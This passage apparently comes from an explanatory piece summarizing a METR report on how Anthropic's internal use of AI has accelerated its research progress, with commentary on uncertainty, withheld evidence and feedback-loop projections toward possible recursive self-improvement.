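The newest evidence comes from METR's examination of internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent about 11 weeks on it and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes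 about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that the acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic hasn't released, which qualifies the picture of a steady index. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step at Claude Mythos.

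Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

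Even if Anthropic did make two years of progress in one year, it would be only one year ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts observes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. It could still end up looking like one. If the pace doubled again in each of the next two years, the three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress at the old rate, putting Anthropic 11 years ahead of the old trend. Feedback loops are common but rarely go that far. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it says it isn't confident in that conclusion, and it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.
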